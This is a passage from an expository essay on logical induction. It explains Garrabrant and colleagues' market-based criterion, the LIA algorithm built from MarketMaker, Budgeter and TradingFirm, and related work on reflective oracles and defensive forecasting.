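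Betting also shows how one set of probabilities could respect both frequencies and logic. When a correction lowered the probability of "the nth digit is a 7" from 60% to 10%, it left three claims, exactly one of which was true, with probabilities that summed to 50%. A coherence gambler could buy one share in each claim for a total of 50 cents and collect a dollar. If a Benford gambler keeps the price of "the nth digit is a 7" near 10 cents, the other two prices must rise by a total of 50 cents before that profit disappears.

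### Prices, proofs and worlds

In the final definition, a *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each day. Each pricing gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. If P<sub>n</sub>(φ) is 0.75, traders can buy or sell shares in φ for 75 cents on day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column of numbers a day. Writing the numbers down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but would have to count if the sum were much longer.

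A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite set of sentences D<sub>1</sub> on the first day, a set D<sub>2</sub> that includes D<sub>1</sub> on the second, and so on. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A deductive process could also represent a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The reasoner's task is to assign good probabilities to sentences before their proofs arrive.

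A *world* is any assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world still counts on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D<sub>n</sub> true. Many of the worlds that count are logically impossible. Suppose the language has separate formulas for "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd". At first, all four combinations of true and false are allowed. Two remain once D<sub>n</sub> includes the statement that exactly one of the sentences is true, and one remains once it includes the answer. These worlds are a version of the "impossible possibilities" that Soares and Fallenstein had asked about.

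### Traders and what they own

A *trader* is a sequence of strategies T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each day. T<sub>n</sub> determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell on day n, based on the prices up to and including that day. These numbers must vary continuously with the prices, which makes it possible to find prices the traders cannot exploit.

One simple strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the strategy buys a tenth of a share in φ and sells a tenth of a share in "not not φ", for a certain profit of one cent. If the gap is only one cent, it trades a hundredth of a share. It works without any estimate of whether φ is true.

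A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, which depends on the world. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day's trading that includes Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. This costs $2.47 overall. If "1+1≠2" is written as the negation of "1+1=2", there are four cases:

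| "1+1=2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $3 | $0.53 |
| True | False | $4 | $1.53 |
| False | True | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| False | False | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Before the deductive process publishes "1+1=2", the trader could be down as much as $6.47. Afterwards, only the first two rows remain, and the trader is at least 53 cents ahead whether or not anyone settles Goldbach's conjecture.

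### The criterion

Take every day n and every world W that still counts on day n, and calculate the trader's net worth in W from all its trades up to that day:

W(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + ... + T<sub>n</sub>).

The trader *exploits* the market if the set of all these values is bounded below but not above, meaning that its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount and its possible winnings have no limit.

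A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that is polynomial in n. The *logical induction criterion* is then:

> A market satisfies the criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process.

Any market that satisfies the criterion is a *logical inductor* over that deductive process.

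Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process publishes "1+1=2" on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are still worthless in some worlds, so it could be down $4.50. On day 10 it has spent $5 on shares that are worth $10 in every remaining world. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, and by day 1,000 it is $500 ahead. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and rises without limit, so it exploits the market.

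If the reasoner had raised the price to $1 on day 11 and kept it there, the trader would have stayed $5 ahead forever, which is not exploitation. A logical inductor can lose money to any trader, but its losses to a trader with bounded risk must eventually stop growing.

In their other example, Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. At first there may be worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost the $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market keeps offering the same prices, the trader can keep buying and so exploit it, even though the process never publishes either sentence by itself.

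### Why the definition has these parts

If shares counted only after the deductive process had settled them, the trader in the last example would never make a profit, and a market could price undecidable sentences in any way. When shares are valued in every remaining world, a trader can profit from incoherent prices even for these sentences.

Without the limit on losses, the criterion would reject markets with good prices. Suppose a market correctly prices a series of coin-like claims at 50 cents each. A trader who stakes $1 and doubles the stake after every loss is another dollar ahead after each win. If only winnings mattered, this trader would count as exploiting the market. But ten losses in a row would cost it $1,023, and a longer run would cost more, so its possible losses have no limit.

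The limit can also disqualify a trader that has found a real mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that buys 10 shares of φ when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then repeats this with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. At prices of 40 and 60 cents, the first two rounds earn $22. The third batch costs $400, so if φ is false, the trader could be down by $378 before it sells. In the fourth round it could be down by $3,778. Because these possible losses keep growing, this trader does not count as exploiting the market, though it would if it traded only one share each round.

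The criterion does not demand logical omniscience, because traders have limited computing time and the reasoner is allowed finite losses. A trader's program can contain a fact like the one de Finetti's bookie used, such as the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, and the trader can profit from it for a while. Once the deductive process publishes the digit, the reasoner can correct the price, and the trader's total gain stays finite. To make unlimited profits from such facts, a trader would have to keep producing new ones, in polynomial time, that the market has not yet priced in.

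The trader's speed also determines which digits of π count as "late". A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader can exploit a market that always prices "the nth digit is a 7" at 10 cents on day n. It would therefore be wrong to require a probability of 10% for every digit. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no efficient trader could calculate the digits directly. If there is no shortcut for computing these digits, 10% is the right probability for a 7.

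Unlike Hacking's limit on bookies, this limit does not depend on the reasoner, which has to withstand the same traders however little reasoning it does. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, and the full paper explains that they chose it because polynomial-time programs are convenient to combine. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that take at most about n<sup>2</sup> steps, would give a reasoner that runs faster but is less capable.

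### Compared with de Finetti's condition

De Finetti's condition rules out every Dutch book, however small the loss and however hard the bets are to find. The logical induction criterion is much weaker. A reasoner can price "even" and "not even" at 60 cents each on day 23, lose 20 cents to anyone who sells it both shares, and still be a logical inductor. It can make any number of such mistakes, as long as no efficient trader can use them to make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

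In one respect, though, the criterion is stricter than coherence. A Dutch book has to win in every case, but a trader only needs unlimited possible winnings to exploit the market. Suppose φ is undecidable and its price falls toward 0. A trader can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but there is always a remaining world in which φ is true and all its shares pay out. This trader exploits the market, but it does not have a Dutch book, because it loses money if φ is false. Coherence alone allows an undecidable sentence to have probability 0.

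### One principle or a list

In 2015, Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could both pass the generalized Benford test and have coherent limits. Any algorithm that did both would have answered the question, even if it did nothing else well. Researchers would then have had to add desiderata and look for another algorithm each time the old one failed.

A single criterion lets researchers investigate properties that nobody had in mind when stating it. To show that every logical inductor has some property, they can describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market without it. But a single criterion is harder to repair if it turns out to be impossible to satisfy, since it may not have an obvious part to remove, whereas researchers can drop an item from a list. The logical induction criterion is fairly easy to adjust, because they can change the class of traders and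 leave the rest alone.

A single condition can also look like a principle when it is only a new name for the list. Anyone can produce such a condition by requiring a reasoner to "satisfy everything on the list", and the same can happen when the condition is about markets. Suppose a definition called a market good if neither the Benford gambler nor the coherence gambler could beat it. That definition would only restate the two original requirements.

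*Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) describes how, in 1919, Richard von Mises tried to define a random sequence of 0s and 1s. He required the frequency of 1s to converge to some value, and to the same value on any infinite part of the sequence that an allowed selection rule picks out. The sequence 010101... fails because a rule can pick out every second digit and get only 1s. The 2015 definition of irreducible patterns takes a similar approach.

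For a frequency of one half, von Mises's condition can be restated as an equivalent casino game. A player bets $1 at a time, may go into unlimited debt, and wins if average profit per round does not converge to 0. In the 1930s Jean Ville changed the rules so that players start with a fixed sum, can bet any part of what they have but cannot go into debt, and win if their money grows without bound.

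Ville proved that his condition was stronger. For any countable family of selection rules, he constructed a sequence that satisfies von Mises's requirements but in which the ones never outnumber the zeros. Suppose such a sequence has 500,500 zeros and 499,500 ones after a million digits. The frequency of ones is 49.95%, which is close to one half. But a player who started with $1 and bet $1 on zero every time would have $1,001 and would never have been in debt. If the surplus of zeros keeps growing, so does the player's money, even while the frequency converges to one half. Ville showed that some player wins against every sequence of this kind, including those in which the surplus does not keep growing.

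According to Bienvenu and Shen, the mathematician William Feller wrote in a review of one of Ville's early papers that he could not see the reason for the change.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer explain in *Defensive Forecasting* that Ville's players can stand in for any standard statistical test of a forecaster's probabilities. If those probabilities give some event less than a 1% chance, a player can bet at the forecaster's own prices in a way that multiplies the player's money more than a hundredfold whenever the event happens. This helps explain why a condition about gamblers can replace so many separate requirements. In their game, however, each outcome becomes known before the next forecast. Logical induction also has to deal with claims that take very long to settle or never settle, so it considers what shares would be worth in many different worlds.

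An example like Ville's shows that the logical induction criterion is more than a restatement of Garrabrant's two targets. Any market that meets both targets can be altered so that it still meets them but a trader can exploit it. Suppose G is an undecidable sentence, and on each day n the altered market prices "G and n=n" and its negation at 60 cents each, leaving every other price alone. Each sentence's price changes on only one day, so the limits are unchanged and still coherent. The market also still passes the Benford test, which covers only sentences that have a proof or a disproof. But each day a trader can sell one share of each sentence for a total of $1.20 and owe exactly $1 in every world, so it exploits the market.

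The condition was stronger than both targets, so it might have been impossible to meet. Later on the day of Garrabrant's walk, Taylor pointed out that they could use the continuity of the gamblers' bets, and the two then found that a market could meet the condition.

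## Building an algorithm that meets the criterion

The criterion requires one market to withstand infinitely many traders, all of whom see the day's prices before they place their orders. The definition does not guarantee that such a market exists. Garrabrant and Taylor proved that one does with a constructive proof, which gives a program for setting the prices. The 2016 paper calls this program LIA, short for "a logical induction algorithm".

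LIA calculates how the traders would respond to various prices, then chooses prices at which they cannot make much money. The prices and trades depend on each other, and for some traders no suitable prices exist.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, Gödel's method gives a sentence χ<sub>n</sub> that means "the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below 50 cents". If the market sets the price at 49 cents, χ<sub>n</sub> is true and a share pays $1. If it sets the price at 50 cents or more, χ<sub>n</sub> is false and a share pays nothing.

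A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. It then gains at least 50 cents on each of these sentences, at any price. If it waits for the deductive process to settle one sentence before it trades in another, it never risks more than 50 cents. No market could satisfy a criterion that covered this trader.

Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader can still switch from buying to selling, but only gradually. For example, it can buy a full share at 49 cents or less, half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50 cents. Above 50 cents it sells gradually more, up to a full share at 51 cents. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At exactly 50 cents, χ<sub>n</sub> is certainly false, but the trader gains nothing because it does not trade.

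The paper enforces continuity by restricting traders to formulas whose operations cannot produce a sudden jump. A formula can contain prices and fractions, combined by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, or dividing by a number that is never less than 1.

The restriction does not weaken the traders much. The coherence gambler bought φ below 40 cents and sold it above 60. A gradual version buys a full share at 40 cents, tapers off to nothing at 45, starts selling at 55 and has sold everything by 60. It makes at least 10 cents instead of 20 each time the price swings from one extreme to the other, which is still enough to exploit a market whose price never settles. However, a gradual trader cannot respond fully to arbitrarily small differences in price.

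The same paradox arises for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If the nth sentence means "my price on day n is below 80 cents", Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price for it on day n converges to 80 cents. The price ends up so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. Traders would buy the sentence if it looked more than 80% likely to be true and sell it if it looked less likely. The fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning to values near 80%.

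They illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this same claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to think it false, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to think it true. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability moves so close to 80% that you can't predict whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

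### MarketMaker: prices for a single trader

The first part of LIA, *MarketMaker*, deals with one trader whose strategy for the day it can inspect. If the trader trades in only one sentence, there are three cases. A trader that would buy at $0 and sell at $1 must do neither at some price in between, because its order changes continuously with the price. MarketMaker chooses that price. If the trader would buy at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $1, the most a share can be worth. If it would sell at every price, MarketMaker sets the price at $0.

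With several sentences, the order for one can depend on the price of another. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not φ". Suppose the trader's strategy has two components:

- It buys 1 − p − q shares of each sentence (a negative number means that it sells).
- It also buys 0.3 − p shares of φ, because about 30% of similar claims have been true.

The trader stops trading in "not φ" only when p + q = 1. The first component then places no orders, so the trader stops trading in φ only when p = 0.3. The price of φ must therefore be 30 cents and the price of "not φ" 70 cents. When researchers tried to combine the earlier algorithms, correcting one probability by itself left the others inconsistent with it. MarketMaker avoids this problem by choosing all the prices together.

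To show that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting them:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, old price of φ + shares of φ ordered at the old prices)).

The rule raises the price of anything the trader would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. It does this by adding a number of shares to a price, which the paper acknowledges is odd, but the proof only needs prices to move in the right direction.

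The possible prices of two sentences form a square, those of three a cube, and those of more a higher-dimensional cube. *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* states that any continuous rule that takes each point of such a cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point unchanged. The price rule is continuous because the trader's orders are, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it cannot profit in any world.

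Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the prices, and they may be irrational numbers that a program cannot write down exactly. MarketMaker instead tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices P<sub>n</sub> that meet a slightly weaker condition:

W(T<sub>n</sub>) ≤ 2<sup>−n</sup> for every world W,

where W(T<sub>n</sub>) is what the trader's order for day n, carried out at those prices, gains in W. Checking a candidate list takes a finite amount of work, because only the sentences in the order matter. For ten sentences, there are at most 1,024 combinations of true and false to check. The search always ends, since continuity ensures that any fractions close enough to the fixed point will pass. (It can take so long that LIA is of no practical use.)

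On the first day the trader can gain at most 50 cents, on the second 25 cents, on the third 12.5 cents, and so on. Its total gain never reaches $1, so it does not exploit the market.

MarketMaker does this without using any proofs. Its guarantee holds for every assignment of true and false to sentences, including contradictory ones. If the trader stops trading in "1+1=2" at 10 cents, MarketMaker will set the price at 10 cents, even if the deductive process published the sentence long ago. The prices are therefore reasonable only if the traders' trades make them so.

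### Budgeter: limiting what each trader can lose

MarketMaker can handle only one trader at a time, but that trader can be arbitrarily complicated. A natural next step is to add all the efficient traders' orders together and treat the sum as one trader.

Simply adding the traders together does not work, because one trader's losses can offset another's winnings. Suppose one trader gains $1 a day from the market forever and another loses $2 a day. Their sum loses $1 a day, which is compatible with MarketMaker's guarantee even though the first trader is exploiting the market.

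*Budgeter* prevents this by giving each trader a fixed budget of b dollars. On day n, it looks at each world W that the deductive process has not ruled out and compares two amounts:

- the money the trader has left in W, which is b + W(T<sub>1</sub> + ... + T<sub>n−1</sub>)
- the amount the trader's new order would lose in W, which is −W(T<sub>n</sub>).

It then multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all these worlds, of

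1 / max(1, loss / money left).

If the trader can afford the order in every world, this factor is 1 and the order goes through unchanged. If the trader has $1.50 left in some world and the order could lose $3 there, the factor is 1/max(1, 2), so Budgeter halves the order. Budgeter also tracks what would have happened without its intervention. Here, the original order would have taken the trader $1.50 over budget, so Budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders.

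The factor depends on the day's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet chosen. But its formula uses only operations that traders may use themselves, so a trader with a budget is still a continuous trader, and MarketMaker can handle it like any other.

A trader that can exploit the market can still do so with a large enough budget. By definition, its losses are limited, and Budgeter never changes its orders if the budget exceeds that limit. Nobody knows the limit in advance, so LIA runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

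The trader that buys one share of "1+1=2" a day shows why this is necessary. Suppose again that the price stays at 50 cents and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. The copy with a $4 budget has spent everything by day 8, and Budgeter closes it down two days before it would have started to profit. The copy with a $5 budget has 50 cents left after day 9 in the worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 the deductive process rules out those worlds, so the copy's nine shares are worth $9 in every remaining world and it has $9.50 to trade with.

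Proofs can therefore affect prices by changing how much traders can bet. A trader can also run the deductive process itself, as fast as its time limit allows, and buy the sentences that the process outputs.

### TradingFirm: combining all the traders

The third part, *TradingFirm*, needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can always determine whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm instead lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every trader on this list is efficient, and every efficient trader appears on it at least once.

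Trader number k joins the firm on day k. Joining late costs it only a finite number of trades, so it cannot turn an exploiting trader into a harmless one. The firm's order for day n is

TradingFirm<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> 2<sup>−k−b</sup> · Budgeter<sub>n</sub>(b, trader k),

where k and b run over all positive whole numbers. The copy of trader 1 with a $1 budget has a weight of 1/4, the copy of trader 3 with a $2 budget has a weight of 1/32, and all the weights sum to 1.

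This sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can still calculate it. Only the first n traders are active on day n. For each of them, the program can use the formulas to calculate an upper limit on what the trader could have lost by then. If the limit is $20, say, budgets above $20 make no difference, so the program can treat all the copies with larger budgets as one copy with their combined weight.

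The weights also limit what the firm can lose. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm loses at most the sum of b · 2<sup>−k−b</sup> over all k and b, which is $2. If some copy's winnings are unbounded, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most $2 on the other copies. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, TradingFirm does too.

### How two traders set a price

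Suppose the firm has only two traders, A and B, and ignore the separate copies for different budgets. At a price of p, A buys 0.8 − p shares of a claim and has weight 1/2. B buys 0.2 − p shares and has weight 1/4. The firm's total order is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At 60 cents, A buys 0.2 shares, or 0.1 after weighting, and B sells 0.4 shares, which is also 0.1 after weighting. If the deductive process then proves the claim, A gains 0.1 × $0.40 = $0.04 and B loses the same amount. If it refutes the claim, A loses $0.06 and B gains it.

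Suppose that each trader has a $1 budget and that a long series of similar claims all turn out to be true, each before the next is traded. The weights never change, but B loses 16 cents of its own budget (before weighting) on each of the first six claims, which leaves it with 4 cents. On the seventh, Budgeter scales B's order down to about 28% of its original size, and the price at which the two orders cancel rises to about 73 cents. B loses the rest of its budget on that claim, and from the eighth claim onward A alone determines the price, which is 80 cents.

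In the full algorithm the change is less abrupt, because copies of B with larger budgets keep trading longer. Another trader, C, may have detected that every claim in the series was true. C would keep buying until the price was close to $1, and each success would let it afford larger orders.

As the example shows, a successful trader wins money mostly from the other members of the firm, because MarketMaker sets prices at which the firm's total order is nearly zero (apart from purchases at about $1 and sales at about 0). The weighted budgets total $2, and MarketMaker adds less than $1 over all time. A copy of trader k with budget b can therefore never win more than 3 · 2<sup>k+b</sup> dollars. For the tenth trader on the list with a $5 budget, this limit is $98,304. The limit is finite, as the criterion requires, but it is high enough that a market can make a great many mistakes before it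 has to stop making them.

### The complete algorithm

On each day n, LIA does the following:

1. It runs the deductive process to obtain D<sub>n</sub>.
2. TradingFirm uses D<sub>n</sub> and the earlier prices to write out its combined order as a formula in today's prices.
3. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this order gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars in any world.
4. LIA publishes these prices, and gives a price of 0 to every sentence that does not appear in the order.

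In symbols,

LIA<sub>n</sub> = MarketMaker<sub>n</sub>(TradingFirm<sub>n</sub>(LIA<sub>1</sub>, ..., LIA<sub>n−1</sub>), LIA<sub>1</sub>, ..., LIA<sub>n−1</sub>).

This avoids the circularity because TradingFirm does not need today's prices as input. It outputs a formula that gives its trades at any prices, and MarketMaker then uses that formula to find suitable prices.

To prove that LIA meets the criterion, suppose an efficient trader exploits LIA's prices. Then TradingFirm exploits them as well, so its possible winnings have no upper limit. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's winnings below $1 in every world, which is a contradiction. So no efficient trader exploits LIA, and LIA is a logical inductor. The argument works for any deductive process, which gives the paper's main theorem that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor.

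The proof uses the polynomial-time restriction only when TradingFirm lists its traders. Any other class of traders would also work, as long as a program can list their strategies, so researchers can adjust the criterion without proving again that a market can meet it.

LIA contains a list of every efficient strategy and a way of letting them correct one another. It therefore has no built-in rules about negations, frequencies or digits of π, and nobody has to think of a particular pattern in advance. It is also very wasteful, because nearly all the strategies on the list are useless.

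### Where the continuity argument came from

According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the use of continuity resembled earlier work on *reflective oracles*. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) studied programs that try to predict each other. If two programs simulate each other, neither ever finishes.

One example is the game of Matching Pennies, in which each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are ordinary programs, and each can perfectly predict the other from its code. If the first player chooses heads, the second chooses tails. But the first player can predict that and so chooses tails instead, which changes the second player's choice, and so on, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

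A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", even when M can consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

This exception handles a program that queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite. A definite "yes" makes the program output 0, and a definite "no" makes it output 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

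Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. They also proved that players who use it to choose their actions reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players choose heads half the time.

The program that contradicts the oracle is very similar to the sentence about its own price. Both paradoxes depend on a sharp switch at a threshold, and an intermediate response at the threshold resolves them. The existence proofs are similar too. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that take each point to a set of points.

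Researchers had also applied Kakutani's theorem directly to probabilities for logical sentences. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes a coherent assignment that gives accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Computing it requires a halting oracle, and this is unavoidable because no program can compute a coherent assignment for a theory such as Peano arithmetic. LIA needs no oracle because it prices only finitely many sentences each day and accepts a small error, but its prices are not guaranteed to be coherent on any particular day.

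### Earlier forecasters and betting markets

MarketMaker also closely resembles a method from statistics. In the game that Vovk and colleagues described in 2005, a bettor announces how much it would stake at each possible forecast, and a forecaster then chooses the forecast. They proved that if the stakes vary continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always prevent the bettor's money from growing. The forecaster chooses a probability at which the stake is zero, or 1 if the bettor would always bet on the event, or 0 if the bettor would always bet against it. For a single sentence, MarketMaker uses the same method.

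They also discussed a version of the paradoxical sentence, which the statistician Philip Dawid had used to show that no forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Their forecaster's probabilities converge to 50%, and an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision cannot detect anything wrong with them.

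A forecaster has to randomize against bettors who switch sharply between buying and selling. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that the randomized method follows from the continuous one. If a forecaster adds a tiny random amount to a price of 50 cents, a trader that switches at exactly 50 cents buys about half the time and sells the other half, so its average trade is close to zero. Randomizing the price therefore has the same effect as making the trader's order change gradually with the price. This helps explain why reflective oracles could use random answers where logical induction uses continuous traders.

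Forecasts made only to defeat a bettor can be surprisingly sensible. Vovk and colleagues tested one such method, K29, on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the frequency of 1s so far. When they then added 1,000 zeros, K29 lowered its forecasts fairly quickly.

But the quality of the forecasts depends on the bettors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an example in which the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The method then predicts that each bit will be the same as the one before. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, it is completely wrong every time after the first, yet after 1,000 bits its average forecast is within 0.1% of the average outcome. LIA avoids such useless forecasts because its traders include one that buys a share whenever the last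 bit was 0 and sells one whenever it was 1.

Pricing many claims together also had some precedent. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the theorem from single yes-or-no events to outcomes with many components. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the underlying idea to a lemma by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, and the version about games to a lemma Takemura proved in 2004. Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention defensive forecasting in their review of related work.

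They do acknowledge a strong resemblance to Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. In that market, each trader has a probability for every event and uses the Kelly rule, which sets each stake so as to maximize the long-run growth of the trader's money. The price at which supply equals demand is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If A has two thirds of the money and believes 80%, and B has one third and believes 20%, the price is 60 cents, the same as in the example with LIA. (LIA's prices are not weighted averages in general. In that example, both traders' orders happened to change with the price at the same rate.)

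If the event happens, A's wealth grows by a factor of 0.8/0.6, to eight ninths of the total, and B's falls to one ninth. These are the probabilities Bayes' theorem would give to "A is right" and "B is right" if their prior probabilities were two thirds and one third. The next price is about 73 cents.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a bound on the market's errors that holds for any sequence of events. LIA has no such bound. They define a forecast's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The market's total loss is at most ln(1/w) more than that of any trader who started with a fraction w of the money. For a trader who started with a thousandth of it, the difference is at most about 6.9, however many events there are.

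In the Kelly market, as in defensive forecasting, everyone learns each outcome before the next round, so each player's wealth is always known. The main new element in LIA's construction is how it tracks traders' wealth while claims remain unsettled. Budgeter calculates the value of a trader's shares in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out, and limits the trader's orders according to the lowest of these values.

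This accounting allows a market in all the sentences of a language, including undecidable ones and ones about the market's own prices. In the Kelly market, a trader must assign an event a probability before betting on it, but LIA also allows traders with no opinion about whether a claim is true, such as the one that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ".

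## Checking the criterion against the list

LIA shows that a market can meet the criterion, but not that meeting it guarantees good reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore looked for efficiently computable traders that would exploit any market that failed to satisfy the desiderata. The resulting theorems apply to every logical inductor, not just LIA.

The criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, including one that nobody could identify in advance. The trader's program can therefore contain a threshold or starting day that someone could know only after watching the market forever. In the sketches below, traders can switch suddenly between buying and selling, whereas in the full proofs they switch gradually.

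### Prices that settle

A price between 0 and 1 that never converges must keep crossing some gap. If the gap is from 40 to 60 cents, the coherence gambler gains at least 20 cents per cycle by buying below the gap and selling above it, so after 1,000 cycles it is at least $200 ahead. It never holds more than one share and can never be down by more than 40 cents. It reacts to price changes and does not need to predict them. Even if the price moved only between 50 and 50.2 cents, the gambler would gain a fifth of a cent per cycle, and its total gain would still grow without limit. Every price in a logical inductor therefore converges.

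The limits must also be coherent. If the price of a theorem settled below $1, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day, as with "1+1=2" at 50 cents. If the price of a refutable sentence settled above $0, a trader could exploit the market by selling a share every day. Coherence also requires the probabilities of two incompatible sentences, φ and ψ, to add up to the probability of "φ or ψ". If they didn't, a trader could exploit the market by making the coherence gambler's trade in the three sentences.

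Demski's 2012 prior already had coherent limits. The more important results are about prices long before the limit.

### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Like an inductively coherent algorithm, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the theorems on a quickly computable list before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>), the probability assigned on day n to the nth theorem, converges to 1 even if the deductive process takes 1 day to prove the first theorem, 10 days the second, 100 days the third, and so on.

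The trader that enforces this waits for a day n on which φ<sub>n</sub> costs less than 90 cents and buys one share. It then waits for the proof, however long that takes, before it looks for another bargain. Each purchase earns at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than 90 cents at stake. If such bargains kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market, so from some day onward φ<sub>n</sub> must cost at least 90 cents on day n. The same argument works for any other price below $1. If the market's prices follow this pattern by day 20, the price of φ<sub>20</sub> is high about 10<sup>19</sup> days before the proof arrives.

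Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and the market to his more rigorous colleague G. H. Hardy. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust later ones before he could prove them.

Comparing the nth sentence with the nth day is less arbitrary than it looks. If a fast program can list φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on, another can list only φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>4</sub>, φ<sub>9</sub> and so on. Applying the theorem to the second list shows that if the market has learned the pattern by day 100, it is already confident of the 10,000th theorem. The same argument works for any polynomial in place of n<sup>2</sup>. A separate theorem shows that once the market becomes confident of φ<sub>n</sub> on a late day, it stays confident.

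The result extends to relations between sentences. Seven lists of claims might be related so that, for every n, exactly three of the seven nth claims are true, though finding out which three takes a very long time. The sum of the seven prices on day n then converges to 3. If the sum were 3.2 on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share of each claim, wait for the proof that exactly three are true, and keep 20 cents each time. Logical inductors therefore also satisfy inductive coherence, which was one of the two separate targets in 2015.

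### Frequencies for claims that look random

The other target was the Benford test. Suppose a fast program lists claims, each of which has a proof or a disproof, and the true ones appear pseudorandomly with frequency 0.301. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth claim on day n converges to 30.1 cents.

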